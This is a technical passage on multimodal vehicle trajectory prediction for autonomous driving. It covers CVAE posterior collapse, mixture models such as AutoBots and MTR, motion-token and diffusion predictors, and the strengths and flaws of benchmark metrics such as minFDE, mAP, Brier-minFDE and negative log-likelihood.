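AgentFormer slightly outperformed Trajectron++, whose errors on nuScenes were 1.88 metres with five trajectories and 1.51 with ten. In the same year, *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction Conditioned on Lane-Graph Traversals* (Deo, Wolff and Beijbom, 2021) reported errors of 1.30 and 1.00 metres with a model that samples a route through the lane network as well as a latent variable.

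### Posterior collapse

The best-known CVAE failure is posterior collapse, in which the decoder learns to ignore z and the posterior equals the prior for every recording. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines this state as a local optimum of the ELBO, so training can get stuck there even if a better solution exists. During training, the usual sign is a KL term close to zero, according to *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019). At test time, all the samples look alike. With a squared-error loss, they would all put the oncoming car about 1 metre to the side, as the single-output model did.

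*Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) gives the two usual explanations for why the decoder ignores z. The KL term pushes the posterior towards the prior, and a powerful decoder can fit the data without z. The problem is worse in prediction because the decoder also receives X. *Deep Sequence Learning for Video Anticipation* (2020) reports that a strong conditioning signal can contain enough information for the decoder to reconstruct the data without z. Having only one recorded future per scene also contributes, because a large enough network can learn to map the past to that future, as *VAE^2* (2021) explains for video prediction.

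Whether collapse lowers the loss depends on how the loss weighs its two terms. At the junction, encoding the manoeuvre in z adds at least 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.33 nats on average. A decoder that ignores z avoids this penalty, but its best output is 1 metre, with an expected squared error of 9 square metres. If the decoder's Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 metre, that error adds 9/2 = 4.5 nats, so using z gives a much lower loss. If the standard deviation is 10 metres, the error adds only 9/200 = 0.045 nats, and ignoring z gives the lower loss.

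Bhattacharyya and colleagues found this kind of failure on HighD, a dataset of German motorway traffic filmed by drone. Only about 10% of its trajectories contain lane changes or interactions, and the rest are roughly straight. In the results below, the CVAE errors are averaged over the best 10% of samples, whereas the feed-forward network makes only one prediction.

| Model | Average error | Final error | Negative log-likelihood |
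|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.45 m | 1.09 m | – |
| CVAE | 0.45 m | 0.96 m | 5.32 |
| CVAE with cyclical KL weight | 0.38 m | 0.80 m | 4.80 |
| CVAE with flow prior | 0.44 m | 0.94 m | 4.71 |
| Flow prior, decoder without X | 0.30 m | 0.57 m | 3.64 |

The plain CVAE's best samples had the same average error as the single prediction, so its random draws were adding almost nothing.

A cyclical schedule repeatedly raises the weight of the KL term from a low value, which gives the decoder time to start using z before the penalty takes effect. This helped on HighD, but *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* notes that raising the weight once is often not enough. A flow prior passes Gaussian noise through a series of invertible functions that depend on the scene, and can produce a distribution with several separate peaks. On its own, it barely reduced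 the errors. The big gain came from removing X from the decoder, so that all information about the scene had to pass through z. This works only if the prior depends on the scene, because z would otherwise contain no information about X at test time.

*Exploring Social Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoder for Interaction Modeling* (2021) describes a related failure, in which the model ignores surrounding agents when it reconstructs a trajectory. The recorded future of the oncoming car already shows that the car waited, so the model can encode this in z without learning that the car waited for a pedestrian. Changing the KL weight doesn't address this. An engineer could check for it by deleting the pedestrian from the input and seeing whether the forecast for the car changes.

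Discrete codes for z have reduced collapse in image generation, and *Trajectory Forecasting through Low-Rank Adaptation of Discrete Latent Codes* (2024) uses them for trajectory prediction.

### Blurred futures and mismatched priors

A model that does use z can still predict paths that nobody would drive. The decoder is a continuous function, so if it outputs 0 metres for one value of z and 10 metres for another, it must output 5 metres for some value in between. Suppose its output rises from 0 to 10 metres as z goes from 1.20 to 1.36. About 3% of draws from N(0, 1) fall in that range, or roughly one blurred path for every three or four sampled turns. On a map, these paths end on a kerb or between two lanes.

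Janjoš and colleagues reduce this problem with a mixture of Gaussians in the latent space. The prior and the posterior each have six weighted components. Each component can specialise in one manoeuvre, while its spread covers variations in speed or path. The weights also provide a probability for each predicted trajectory. However, a mixture doesn't always prevent collapse, and it didn't help when Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried one on HighD.

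Another failure arises because the decoder trains on values of z drawn from the posterior but receives values drawn from the prior at test time. If the two distributions differ, some test-time draws come from regions that were rare or absent in training. A model with this problem reconstructs recorded futures well but generates poor new ones.

The clearest demonstration comes from Janjoš and colleagues, who trained several models on photographs of faces and measured the realism of their output with a standard score, where lower is better. A plain CVAE scored 59.7 when reconstructing existing photographs and 62.6 when generating new ones. A version with a different sampling method reconstructed photographs better, at 47.9, but generated much worse ones, at 98.5. Without retraining the network, the team then changed only the distribution from which it drew z, which improved the score for new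 images to 48.5.

This remedy is called conditional ex-post estimation. After training, engineers collect the posterior and prior encodings of every training example and fit a large mixture of Gaussians to the pairs. For a new scene, the model computes the prior encoding and uses the mixture to get a distribution over the posterior encodings that tended to accompany similar prior encodings. It then draws z from that distribution instead of from the prior.

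*Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories for Autonomous Driving from Latent Features* (Janjoš, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), puts these remedies in the context of broader problems with latent spaces. It attributes the trade-off between good reconstructions and good samples to several possible causes, including a prior that is too simple and a poorly chosen weight for the KL term. It also proposes replacing the KL term with a different distance measure, which produced sharper images and addresses posterior collapse, but the resulting loss is no longer a proper lower bound on the likelihood.

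### Rare manoeuvres and small samples

A CVAE that has learned exactly the right distribution can still miss a turn if it draws too few samples. If the turn has a 10% chance, the probability that six independent samples all go straight is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, so the planner would get no warning of the turn 53% of the time. The probability of missing the turn falls to 35% with ten samples and 12% with 20. The model needs 29 samples to include the turn with at least 95% probability, or 299 for a manoeuvre with a probability of 1%.

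Random sampling also makes the forecast unsteady. If the model draws six new samples at every update and the scene stays the same, the turn will appear in only one of two consecutive forecasts about half the time. Janjoš and colleagues warn that a planner may receive significantly different futures from one call to the next for this reason. Six samples also don't give a usable probability, because the share that turn must be a multiple of one-sixth, such as 0%, 17% or 33%, and so can't be 10%.

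One remedy is to draw many samples and combine similar ones. Deo and colleagues draw 200 trajectories, group them into ten clusters and output the centre of each. The chance that 200 independent samples all miss a turn with a 10% probability is less than one in a billion, although the clustering could still merge a small group of turns with other paths.

Janjoš and colleagues replace the random draws with sigma points, a fixed set of points with the same mean and covariance as the distribution. For n latent numbers there are 2n + 1 points (65 for 32 latent numbers), which are the mean and, along each axis, one point √n standard deviations to either side of it. The same scene then always produces the same forecast, but the fixed points can miss a manoeuvre every time. In the junction example with one latent number, the sigma points are −1, 0 and 1, all below the 1.28 needed for a turn.

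The team compared these methods on INTERACTION, a dataset of merges, roundabouts and junctions, by predicting three seconds ahead from one second of history. Every version below outputs six trajectories.

| Version | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Six random samples | 0.149 m | 0.478 m |
| Six sigma points | 0.145 m | 0.452 m |
| 65 random samples, clustered | 0.134 m | 0.454 m |
| 65 sigma points, clustered | 0.130 m | 0.400 m |
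| 65 sigma points, ex-post estimation, clustered | 0.122 m | 0.379 m |
| Gaussian mixture, random samples | 0.101 m | 0.301 m |
| Gaussian mixture, sigma points | 0.097 m | 0.283 m |

The mixture helped most, and with it the choice between random samples and sigma points made little difference. Part of the mixture's advantage may come from the way it was scored, because its reconstruction error in training counts only the component closest to the recorded trajectory, just as minADE and minFDE count only the closest prediction. For the clustered versions, when the team used each cluster's share of the samples as its probability, the resulting distribution fitted the data poorly.

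Drawing more samples doesn't help if z has learned to represent the wrong kind of variation. Deo and colleagues tested a version of their model that relied on a latent variable alone. They trained it directly on the error of the closest trajectory, without a posterior network. Its ten trajectories varied in speed but nearly always followed a single route, ending in only 1.22 different lanes on average. When the model also sampled a route from the lane network, the average number of lanes rose to 1.41, and the share of cases in which all ten trajectories missed the recorded one by more than 2 metres fell from 43% to 37%.

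### CVAEs in 2025 and 2026

Recent CVAEs often target particular kinds of traffic. *IntTrajSim* (2025) and *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) model vehicles at junctions. Like Trajectron++, both use a discrete z, and theirs has 25 possible values. *Multi-Agent Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with a Transformer-enhanced Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2025) puts Transformer layers in both the encoder and the decoder. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) covers drivers who find a crashed vehicle ahead, and combines samples of z with a prediction of how the vehicles will interact. Latent variables can also compress plans for the ego vehicle, as in *LAP* (2025).

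The best evidence on how CVAEs compare with other predictors comes from Konstantinidis and colleagues, who built several joint predictors from the same base model and tested them on Argoverse 2. They trained the CVAE with two values of β, the weight on the KL term. The final error below is averaged over all agents in the best of six joint futures.

| Model | Final error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
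| Best model without latent variables | 2.20 m | 0.85% |
| CVAE, β = 0.05 | 2.06 m | 1.65% |
| CVAE, β = 0.5 | 2.09 m | 1.21% |

The CVAEs predicted positions more accurately, but their forecasts contained more collisions between agents. Konstantinidis and colleagues suggest that the prior sometimes produces unrealistic combinations of latent values. Their CVAE, like AgentFormer, has a separate latent variable for each agent, and they propose trying a single one for the whole scene. The CVAEs took longer to converge, so they were trained for 80 passes through the data instead of the 50 used for the other models.

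In one scene, a vehicle had to give way to another and then turned left. None of the six futures from the model without latent variables included the left turn, and in one of them both vehicles suddenly drove backwards. The CVAE with β = 0.05 predicted that the vehicle would give way and then either turn left or go straight. With β = 0.5, the futures were all plausible but differed only slightly. The final errors of the two CVAEs differed by just 3 centimetres, so the benchmark score gave little sign that one had partly collapsed.

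In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a CVAE to deliberately generate rare events. They train it on a mixture of ordinary and dangerous traffic, freeze it, and then train a second network to move values of z from the prior towards those that the posterior assigns to dangerous scenes. Training the two networks together was often unstable. Only about 500 of their dangerous scenes came from real driving, so they added roughly ten times as many from simulation. On held-out real scenes, 46% of the generated scenarios were near misses, compared with 23% for the plain CVAE. The average displacement from the recorded trajectories rose from 5.7 to 6.5. The method suits creating test scenarios, but a predictor that sampled this way would greatly overstate how often dangerous manoeuvres occur.

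## Choosing how the model outputs its possible futures

A CVAE may have to draw dozens of samples before one of them includes a rare turn, and the samples come without probabilities. Mozaffari, Alipour Sormoli and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Manoeuvre and Trajectory Prediction for Automated Driving on Highways*, point out that both are problems for a planner, which has to assess the risk of unlikely futures as well as likely ones. Many predictors avoid them by fixing the number of modes in advance and outputting one trajectory and one probability for each. Such a predictor is a mixture model:

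p(Y | X) = Σₖ pₖ(X) p(Y | k, X)

Here pₖ is the probability of mode k, and p(Y | k, X) is usually a Gaussian around that mode's predicted position at each time step. Many leading Transformer predictors have this form. Like variational autoencoders, they use a latent variable, but k has only a few possible values, so the model can sum over all of them exactly and needs no posterior network or random draws during training.

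### AutoBots: a learned seed for each mode

In AutoBots, each mode starts from its own seed, a matrix of learned numbers with one column for each future time step. The nuScenes version has ten seeds, each with 12 columns of 128 numbers. The decoder combines a seed with the encoded scene and outputs a Gaussian for every step in a single pass. A second set of learned vectors, one per mode, attends to the scene to produce the probability of each mode.

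When AutoBots forecasts several agents, they all get the same seed, so each mode describes a future for the whole scene, such as the oncoming car waiting while the pedestrian crosses.

Girgis and colleagues train the model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which mode produced each recording and updating the modes to fit those estimates. Suppose that at the junction the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to going straight and 0.1 to turning. The recorded path has a likelihood of 0.02 under the straight mode and 0.4 under the turning mode.

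| Mode | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.31 |
| Turn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.69 |

The products add up to 0.058, which is the exact likelihood of the recording, and dividing each product by this sum gives the posterior r. The model then adjusts its weights to increase

Σₖ rₖ [log p(Y | k, X) + log pₖ(X)],

so the turning mode gets 69% of the weight in this update. The update also raises the predicted probability of a turn from 0.1 towards 0.69. Most recordings of similar scenes show the car going straight and push that probability back down, so it should settle near 10% if the modes are well separated.

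A mode can also raise its likelihood by becoming very wide, like the single Gaussian that covered both manoeuvres at the junction. Girgis and colleagues discourage this by adding a penalty,

λ maxₖ Σₜ H(p(Yₜ | k, X)),

where H is the entropy, which grows with the spread of the Gaussian. Only the mode with the highest total entropy pays the penalty. In a toy experiment with a moving particle, the model without the penalty used one wide mode for all the short trajectories. With the penalty, each kind of trajectory got its own narrow mode. On nuScenes, raising λ from 0 to 40 cut the average error of the best of ten trajectories from 1.29 to 1.11 metres and the share of trajectories that left the road from 10% to 4%. The drawback is that the predicted spread becomes a less reliable measure of uncertainty, because the penalty favours narrow forecasts whether or not the data justify them.

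### Training only the closest mode

Most later mixture predictors use a simpler rule, often called winner-takes-all. The mode closest to the recorded trajectory gets all of the weight and the others get none. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Mixture Models for Multi-Agent Simulation*, describe this as an approximation to expectation-maximisation, in which a hard choice replaces the posterior. In the example above, weights of 0 and 1 would replace 0.31 and 0.69. If k* is the winning mode, the loss is

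L = −log pₖ* − Σₜ log N(yₜ; μₖ*,ₜ, Σₖ*,ₜ),

where yₜ is the recorded position and N is the Gaussian density. The first term trains the probabilities and the second trains the trajectory.

*Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) gives two reasons for the switch. Training the full mixture often makes all the modes nearly identical, and expectation-maximisation takes a lot of computation. The second reason seems weaker when there are few modes, since Girgis and colleagues trained their ten-mode nuScenes model in three hours on one consumer graphics card.

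Training only the closest mode can leave some modes unused. Suppose a two-mode model starts with predictions of 0 and 30 metres to the side, and the recordings end at 0 or 10. The first mode is closer to every recording, so it trains on all of them and settles at their mean, 1 metre, which is the same mistake a single-output model makes. The second mode is never the closest, so it gets no training and stays at 30.

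*Divide-and-Conquer for Lane-Aware Diverse Trajectory Prediction* (2021) discusses a remedy that trains all the modes at first and gradually reduces the number of winners to one. Both modes in the example would first move close to 1 metre. If one ended up at 0.9 and the other at 1.1, they would then separate, because the straight recordings would train the first and the turns would train the second. The paper's own method splits the modes into smaller and smaller groups, which also gives each mode some data to learn from.

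Poor probabilities are harder to fix. If two modes give nearly the same straight path, small differences decide which one wins, and the network can't predict which it will be. Lin and colleagues trained models with different numbers of modes and scored them on Waymo's data. The last column is mAP, a score from 0 to 1 that depends on how well a model ranks its trajectories by probability.

| Trajectories scored | minFDE | mAP |
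|---|---|---|
| All 3 | 1.96 m | 0.336 |
| All 6 | 1.66 m | 0.288 |
| All 16 | 1.18 m | 0.204 |
| The 6 most probable of 16 | 2.02 m | 0.194 |

As expected, minFDE falls across the first three rows, because more modes give the model more chances to come close to the recording. But the 16-mode model ranked its trajectories so badly that its six highest-ranked had a higher error than the three-mode model's full set.

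The share of trajectories that show a manoeuvre is also a poor estimate of its probability. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, prove that training only on the output closest to the recorded trajectory makes the density of the outputs approach roughly the square root of the true density. If the two manoeuvres at the junction are equally spread out, their probabilities of 90% and 10% become shares of 75% and 25%, in proportion to √0.9 and √0.1. A planner that counted trajectories would overestimate the chance of a turn by a factor of two and a half.

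### MTR: queries with anchors

The Motion Transformer (MTR) gives each mode a fixed region to cover. *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) clusters the end points of recorded trajectories into 64 groups and uses the centres as anchors, one per mode. In training, the mode whose anchor is closest to the recorded end point wins, regardless of its current prediction. With anchors at 0 and 10 metres, recordings of straight driving and of turns would train different modes from the start.

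Each mode has two queries in the decoder. One represents the anchor and never changes, so the mode keeps its identity. The other represents the end of the mode's predicted trajectory, which the model revises in each of six decoder layers. After each revision, the decoder gathers the 128 map lines closest to the new trajectory. The turning mode therefore receives details of the side street, while the straight mode receives details of the road ahead.

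A planner or a benchmark may accept only six futures, so MTR has to prune its 64. It keeps the most probable trajectory, deletes any others that end within 2.5 metres of it, and repeats this with the trajectories that remain. Shi and colleagues also trained a version with six modes, which needs no pruning. Six anchors would be too far apart, so this version trains the mode with the closest prediction instead of the one with the closest anchor.

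| Version | minFDE | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 64 anchored modes, pruned to 6 | 1.23 m | 0.416 |
| 6 modes without anchors | 1.04 m | 0.325 |

The version without anchors predicted trajectories closer to the recorded ones, while the anchored version assigned better probabilities. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that pruning accounts for some of the difference in distance.

Other designs choose the winner differently. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Motion Prediction with Stacked Transformers*, found that training the closest mode worked with six modes but led to collapse when they added more. They instead divided the area around the vehicle into regions, assigned several modes to each, and trained every mode in the region where the recording ends. Mozaffari and colleagues train the mode that gives the highest probability to the recorded sequence of lane changes, regardless of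 distance, so a trajectory can't win by passing close to the recording while performing the wrong manoeuvre.

MTR uses the same anchors in every scene, even if some fall where there is no road. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) generates new ones for each scene. Forecasts for pedestrians and cyclists also improved, although those agents didn't use the new anchors directly, so it is unclear how much the anchors helped. *Recall to Predict* (2026) draws on a bank of 4,096 trajectories and outputs six modes without pruning. It still needs an extra loss to stop the model from retrieving nearly the same trajectories every time.

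### Motion tokens

MotionLM divides the future into half-second steps and chooses one of 169 motion tokens for each agent at each step, much as a language model chooses the next word. It has no fixed set of modes. Each token specifies how the agent's movement changes along two axes, with 13 options for each axis. The zero option repeats the previous movement, and neighbouring options differ by about 0.28 metres. A car that travelled 5 metres in the last half-second travels another 5 metres with the zero option, or about 4.4 metres with the option two places lower. An eight-second forecast takes 16 tokens per agent.

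Training maximises the probability of each recorded token given the scene and the recorded tokens before it, so there is no latent variable and no winning mode. To make a forecast, the model samples a token for every agent at each step, and the agents attend to one another's tokens from earlier steps. If the pedestrian steps out in the first second, the oncoming car can respond in later steps. Within a step, the model samples each agent's token independently. *MotionLM* justifies this with evidence that drivers need at least half a second to lift off the accelerator when a car ahead brakes. Predicted agents collided in 2.9% of scenes, compared with 4.0% when they could not attend to one another's tokens.

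Girgis and colleagues had less success without a latent variable. Their version of AutoBots that sampled each position in turn had an error of 1.34 metres for the best of ten trajectories, compared with 1.05 for the full model. One likely reason is that it sampled from a single Gaussian at each step, which can't divide its probability between turning and going straight the way a distribution over 169 tokens can.

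A complete sequence of sampled tokens is called a rollout. MotionLM generates many of them, clusters them into six modes and estimates the probability of each. Using more rollouts lowers the error but takes longer, as these results for a single model forecasting two agents show:

| Rollouts | minFDE | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.59 m | 20 ms |
| 64 | 2.44 m | 44 ms |
| 256 | 2.40 m | 138 ms |

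Estimating the probabilities accurately also takes many rollouts. If a turn has a true probability of 10%, the estimate from 16 rollouts has a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, which falls to 1.9 with 256. At each step, MotionLM also samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. This improves the quality of the samples, but a rare manoeuvre that depends on a discarded token cannot appear, however many rollouts the model generates.

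Most of MotionLM's successors simulate traffic. Lin and colleagues list Trajeglish, SMART and KiGRAS, which have vocabularies of 384 to 3,969 tokens. They also show that these are mixture models. At each step, every token is a mode with a fixed anchor, and the model learns only the probability of each.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to recorded trajectories. To make a forecast, it starts from random noise and refines it over several passes. Different starting noise can lead to different futures. It can refine all the agents' trajectories together, which lets it coordinate them.

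*Groups Shape Futures, Futures Define Groups* (2026) uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, to forecast the movements of sports players. At each of ten steps, the model predicts the finished trajectory and moves the noisy one a fraction Δt/(1 − t) of the way towards it, where t rises from 0 to 1 in increments of Δt = 0.1. The first step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, the sixth covers a fifth, and the last covers all of it. If a car's sideways position starts at 40 metres and the network predicts 10 metres at every step, the position is 37 metres after one step, 25 after five and 10 after ten. The network can also change its prediction from step to step.

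As with a CVAE, the samples have no probabilities attached. Each batch of samples also takes several passes, whereas AutoBots needs only one.

### How the forms compare

| Output form | Probabilities | Coordination between agents | Work per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE samples | From a separate classifier or many samples | Depends on the decoder | One decoding per sample |
| AutoBots seeds | One per mode | Shared mode for the whole scene | One pass |
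| MTR queries | One per mode | None between the outputs | One pass, then pruning |
| Motion tokens | From counting rollouts | At every half-second step | 16 steps for each of many rollouts |
| Diffusion | From many samples | If the model refines agents together | Several passes |

To forecast two agents jointly, MTR multiplies their separate probabilities and keeps the six most likely of the 36 combinations. In the junction example, this method gave a 5% chance to a car turning into a crossing pedestrian. Yet on Waymo's validation data for interacting agents, MTR did better than a single MotionLM model, with a minFDE of 2.05 metres against 2.39 and an mAP of 0.199 against 0.169. MotionLM beat MTR on both scores only as an ensemble of eight models, which then needed just 16 rollouts each. Both scores reward a close match to the recording in one of six joint futures, and they can be good even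 if the agents collide in the other five.

MTR and AutoBots also differ in their encoders and training, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the output form. Lin and colleagues isolated that effect better by building several models with the same encoder and about four million parameters each. They tested the models on traffic simulation, using Waymo's realism score.

| Output form | Modes per step | Realism |
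|---|---|---|
| Motion tokens | 2,048 | 0.762 |
| Learned queries without anchors | 6 | 0.763 |
| Anchors with learned adjustments | 2,048 | 0.768 |

Six modes did as well as 2,048 tokens, and letting the model adjust its anchors helped slightly. The training data mattered much more. In a smaller test, the token model scored 0.667 when it trained on ordinary recordings and 0.759 when its training inputs included its own earlier choices. Token models often get the second kind of training automatically, which may explain much of their reputation. VBD, a diffusion model with 12 million parameters, scored 0.720 on the same benchmark but wasn't part of the controlled comparison. The team's own models all took 33 to 36 milliseconds per simulation step. Simulation requires only one plausible future at a time, so these results don't show which form gives a planner the best set of alternatives.

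Mixtures have done well in Waymo's contests. MTR won the motion prediction contest in 2022, and its successor MTR++ won in 2023, according to the project's page, *Motion Transformer (MTR)*. Zhou and colleagues' model, which won the 2025 contest for interacting agents, also outputs a small set of trajectories with confidence scores, but it generates them one after another.

A mixture is the easiest form for a planner to use, because it provides a short list of futures with probabilities and always gives the same output for the same scene. The advantage of motion tokens is that a planner can fix the ego vehicle's tokens to a proposed plan and let the model generate, step by step, how other road users respond.

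This works only if the other agents can't see the rest of the plan in advance. Suppose the ego vehicle has stopped behind another car and the planner is evaluating a plan to move forward. In recordings, the car behind usually moves because the car in front has moved. A model given the whole plan may therefore predict that the front car will drive off, and the planner would accept a plan that ends in a collision. In *MotionLM*'s tests, however, giving the model the whole plan improved the benchmark score more, raising mAP by 8.2% compared with 3.7% for the step-by-step method.

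## Scoring predictions against recorded traffic

Benchmark organisers test a predictor by hiding the end of each recording, having the model forecast it, and comparing the forecast with what was recorded. There are many ways to make this comparison, and they can rank the same predictors in opposite orders.

### Distance errors

Most scores start from the distance in metres between the predicted position ŷ and the recorded position y. For one agent and predicted trajectory k, over T time steps, the average and final displacement errors are

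ADEₖ = (1/T) Σₜ |ŷₖ,ₜ − yₜ|

FDEₖ = |ŷₖ,T − y_T|.

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast and the recording over all time steps, while final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. If a forecast drifts away from the recording at a steady rate, its ADE is about half its FDE.

When a model outputs K trajectories, the usual scores keep only the smallest error:

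minADE_K = minₖ ADEₖ

minFDE_K = minₖ FDEₖ

*Recover to Predict* (2026) averages these minimums over all agents. According to *RESET* (2023), evaluation on Argoverse 2 instead takes minADE from the predicted trajectory whose endpoint is closest to the recorded one. That value can exceed the true minimum, so minADE values from different papers may not be comparable.

Averaging over agents can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose predictor A is off by 0.4 metres when the oncoming car at the junction goes straight and by 3.0 metres when it turns. Predictor B is off by 0.7 and 1.0 metres. With turns in 10% of cases, A averages 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.66 metres and B averages 0.73. A ranks first, although it badly misplaces the car in the one manoeuvre that could cause a crash. B would take the lead only if more than 13% of cars turned. Other ways of summarising the same errors all favour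 B:

| Summary | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.66 m | 0.73 m |
| Share of errors above 2 m | 10% | 0% |
| Average with both manoeuvres weighted equally | 1.70 m | 0.85 m |
| Average of the worst 10% of cases | 3.0 m | 1.0 m |

*GContextFormer* (2025) reports a worst-case score, the conditional value at risk. Prediction errors also seem to fall into groups. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that a model with a low-error group and a high-error group fitted the errors well on three datasets. The high-error group made up between 5.9% and 42.3% of cases, depending on the prediction model and dataset. The paper calls this group "high-risk" but separates the groups only by error size, and a large error about a car driving away from the ego vehicle may be harmless.

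### What the best of K leaves out

Each scene has only one recorded future, so a fair score shouldn't penalise a model for including a plausible turn that didn't occur. Counting only the smallest error among the predictions avoids this penalty, but it ignores the probabilities the model assigns to them. A model that predicts one straight path and one turn gets the same minimum final displacement error (minFDE) whether it gives the turn a probability of 10% or 90%.

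The score also doesn't measure how unrealistic the other K − 1 trajectories are, which is why AutoBots' minADE rose so little without its map. Separate checks can catch some of these trajectories. The nuScenes benchmark reports how often trajectories leave the road, and *RESET* counts trajectories with turns too tight for a vehicle to drive.

A more basic objection is that the car doesn't know which of the K trajectories is best until the future has happened. *GContextFormer* defends the minimum by saying that later software can use the most suitable prediction, but that software would have to identify it without seeing the future. For this reason, the 2026 study *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* averages ADE and FDE over all 20 of its samples, arguing that the minimum lets an occasional lucky sample make a model look better than it is.

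Averaging over samples has the opposite flaw. Suppose a model's samples match the true probabilities at the junction, with 90% ending at 0 metres and 10% at 10 metres. Its average error is 0.1 × 10 = 1 metre when the car goes straight and 0.9 × 10 = 9 metres when it turns, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 metres overall. A model that never predicts a turn averages only 0.1 × 10 = 1 metre, so it scores better despite giving the planner no warning of turns. Scoring only the most probable trajectory creates a similar bias. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which that approach favoured single-trajectory models, even when their forecasts were unrealistic.

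### Miss rate and mean average precision

The miss rate is the share of agents for which none of the K predicted trajectories comes close enough to the recording. On Argoverse 2, a trajectory must end within 2 metres of the recorded endpoint. The score depends only on whether a prediction meets that threshold, so a final error of 2.1 metres counts the same as one of 30 metres.

Waymo uses a rectangle instead of a circle because a sideways error may put a car in the wrong lane, while an error along the road may only mean a wrong speed. *The WayHome* (2023) gives the limits for predictions three seconds ahead as 1 metre sideways and 2 metres lengthways. These limits are halved for agents moving slower than 1.4 metres per second and increase with speed to full size at 11 metres per second. A car that starts at 6.2 metres per second, halfway between these speeds, has limits of 0.75 and 1.5 metres.

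Waymo's main score, mean average precision (mAP), also depends on how a model ranks its trajectories. According to Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, the calculation first groups agents by their recorded motion: stationary, straight, straight-left, straight-right, left, right, left U-turn or right U-turn. Within each group, it sorts all predicted trajectories by confidence and marks each as a match or a miss.

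For example, two recorded cars turn left, and a model predicts two trajectories for each. As the four trajectories are checked one by one, precision is the share of those checked so far that match a car's recorded path, and recall is the share of the two cars matched so far.

| Confidence | Trajectory | Result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Car 1 straight | Miss | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Car 2 turns | Match | 1/2 | 1/2 |
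| 0.3 | Car 2 straight | Miss | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | Car 1 turns | Match | 1/2 | 1 |

The average precision is

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ,

where Rₙ is the recall after n trajectories and Pₙ is the highest precision at that recall or above. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the model swapped its two confidences for car 1, both matches would be at the top of the list and the average precision would be 1. The trajectories would be the same, so minFDE wouldn't change.

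If several trajectories match the same agent, only the most confident one counts as a match. Ordinary mAP counts the others as misses, while the "soft" version that Waymo now uses for its rankings ignores them. The final score is an average over the eight groups, so rare U-turns count as much as the large group of cars going straight. Ettinger and colleagues chose this averaging to balance the different behaviours, and it would help predictor B.

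mAP doesn't measure whether a model's probabilities are accurate. Waymo uses only the order of the confidences and doesn't require them to add up to 1, so halving them all would leave the mAP unchanged.

### Scoring the probabilities

Argoverse 2 ranks its entries by a score that adds a penalty for low confidence in the best trajectory. *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (2024) gives the penalty as (1 − p)², so

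Brier-minFDE = FDEₖ* + (1 − pₖ*)²,

where k* is the trajectory that ends closest to the recording. If a model predicts both manoeuvres at the junction perfectly and gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, its expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. With equal probabilities the penalty is 0.25, and with the two reversed it is 0.73. No other pair of probabilities scores better than the true ones.

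This is no longer true with three or more trajectories. The full Brier score compares every predicted probability with what happened, but the Argoverse penalty uses only one of them. Suppose a driver goes straight with a probability of 60%, turns right with 30% and turns left with 10%. Reporting these probabilities gives an expected penalty of 0.324. Reporting 67%, 33% and 0% gives 0.300, so a model gets a lower penalty by ruling out the left turn.

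The negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoids this problem. For a mixture model it is

NLL = −log Σₖ pₖ p(Y | k, X),

which depends on the positions, their predicted spread and the probabilities together. If two models place both manoeuvres equally well, only their probabilities separate them. At the junction, the true 90% and 10% add 0.33 nats on average, equal probabilities add 0.69, and giving the turn only 1% adds 0.47. The penalty grows without limit as the probability of something that happens approaches zero, so a few bad forecasts can dominate the average.

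Thiede and Brahma recommend reporting the likelihood alongside the best-of-K error, because best-of-K error rewards a model for spreading its predictions too widely. A CVAE that outputs only samples has no density to evaluate. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes the usual workaround of estimating a density by placing a small Gaussian around each sample. The result then depends partly on the width of those Gaussians. Bouzidi and colleagues use a likelihood variant called minNLL, which scores only the best-fitting mode.

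Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, object that NLL doesn't reward a model for predicting plausible futures that didn't happen in the recording. This is true of any single scene, but over many similar scenes, a model that leaves out the turn incurs a large penalty in the 10% of cases where it occurs.

Calibration asks more directly whether the probabilities are right. Among all the cases in which a calibrated model gives a turn a probability of 10%, the car turns 10% of the time. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes the standard measure, expected calibration error, which sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence:

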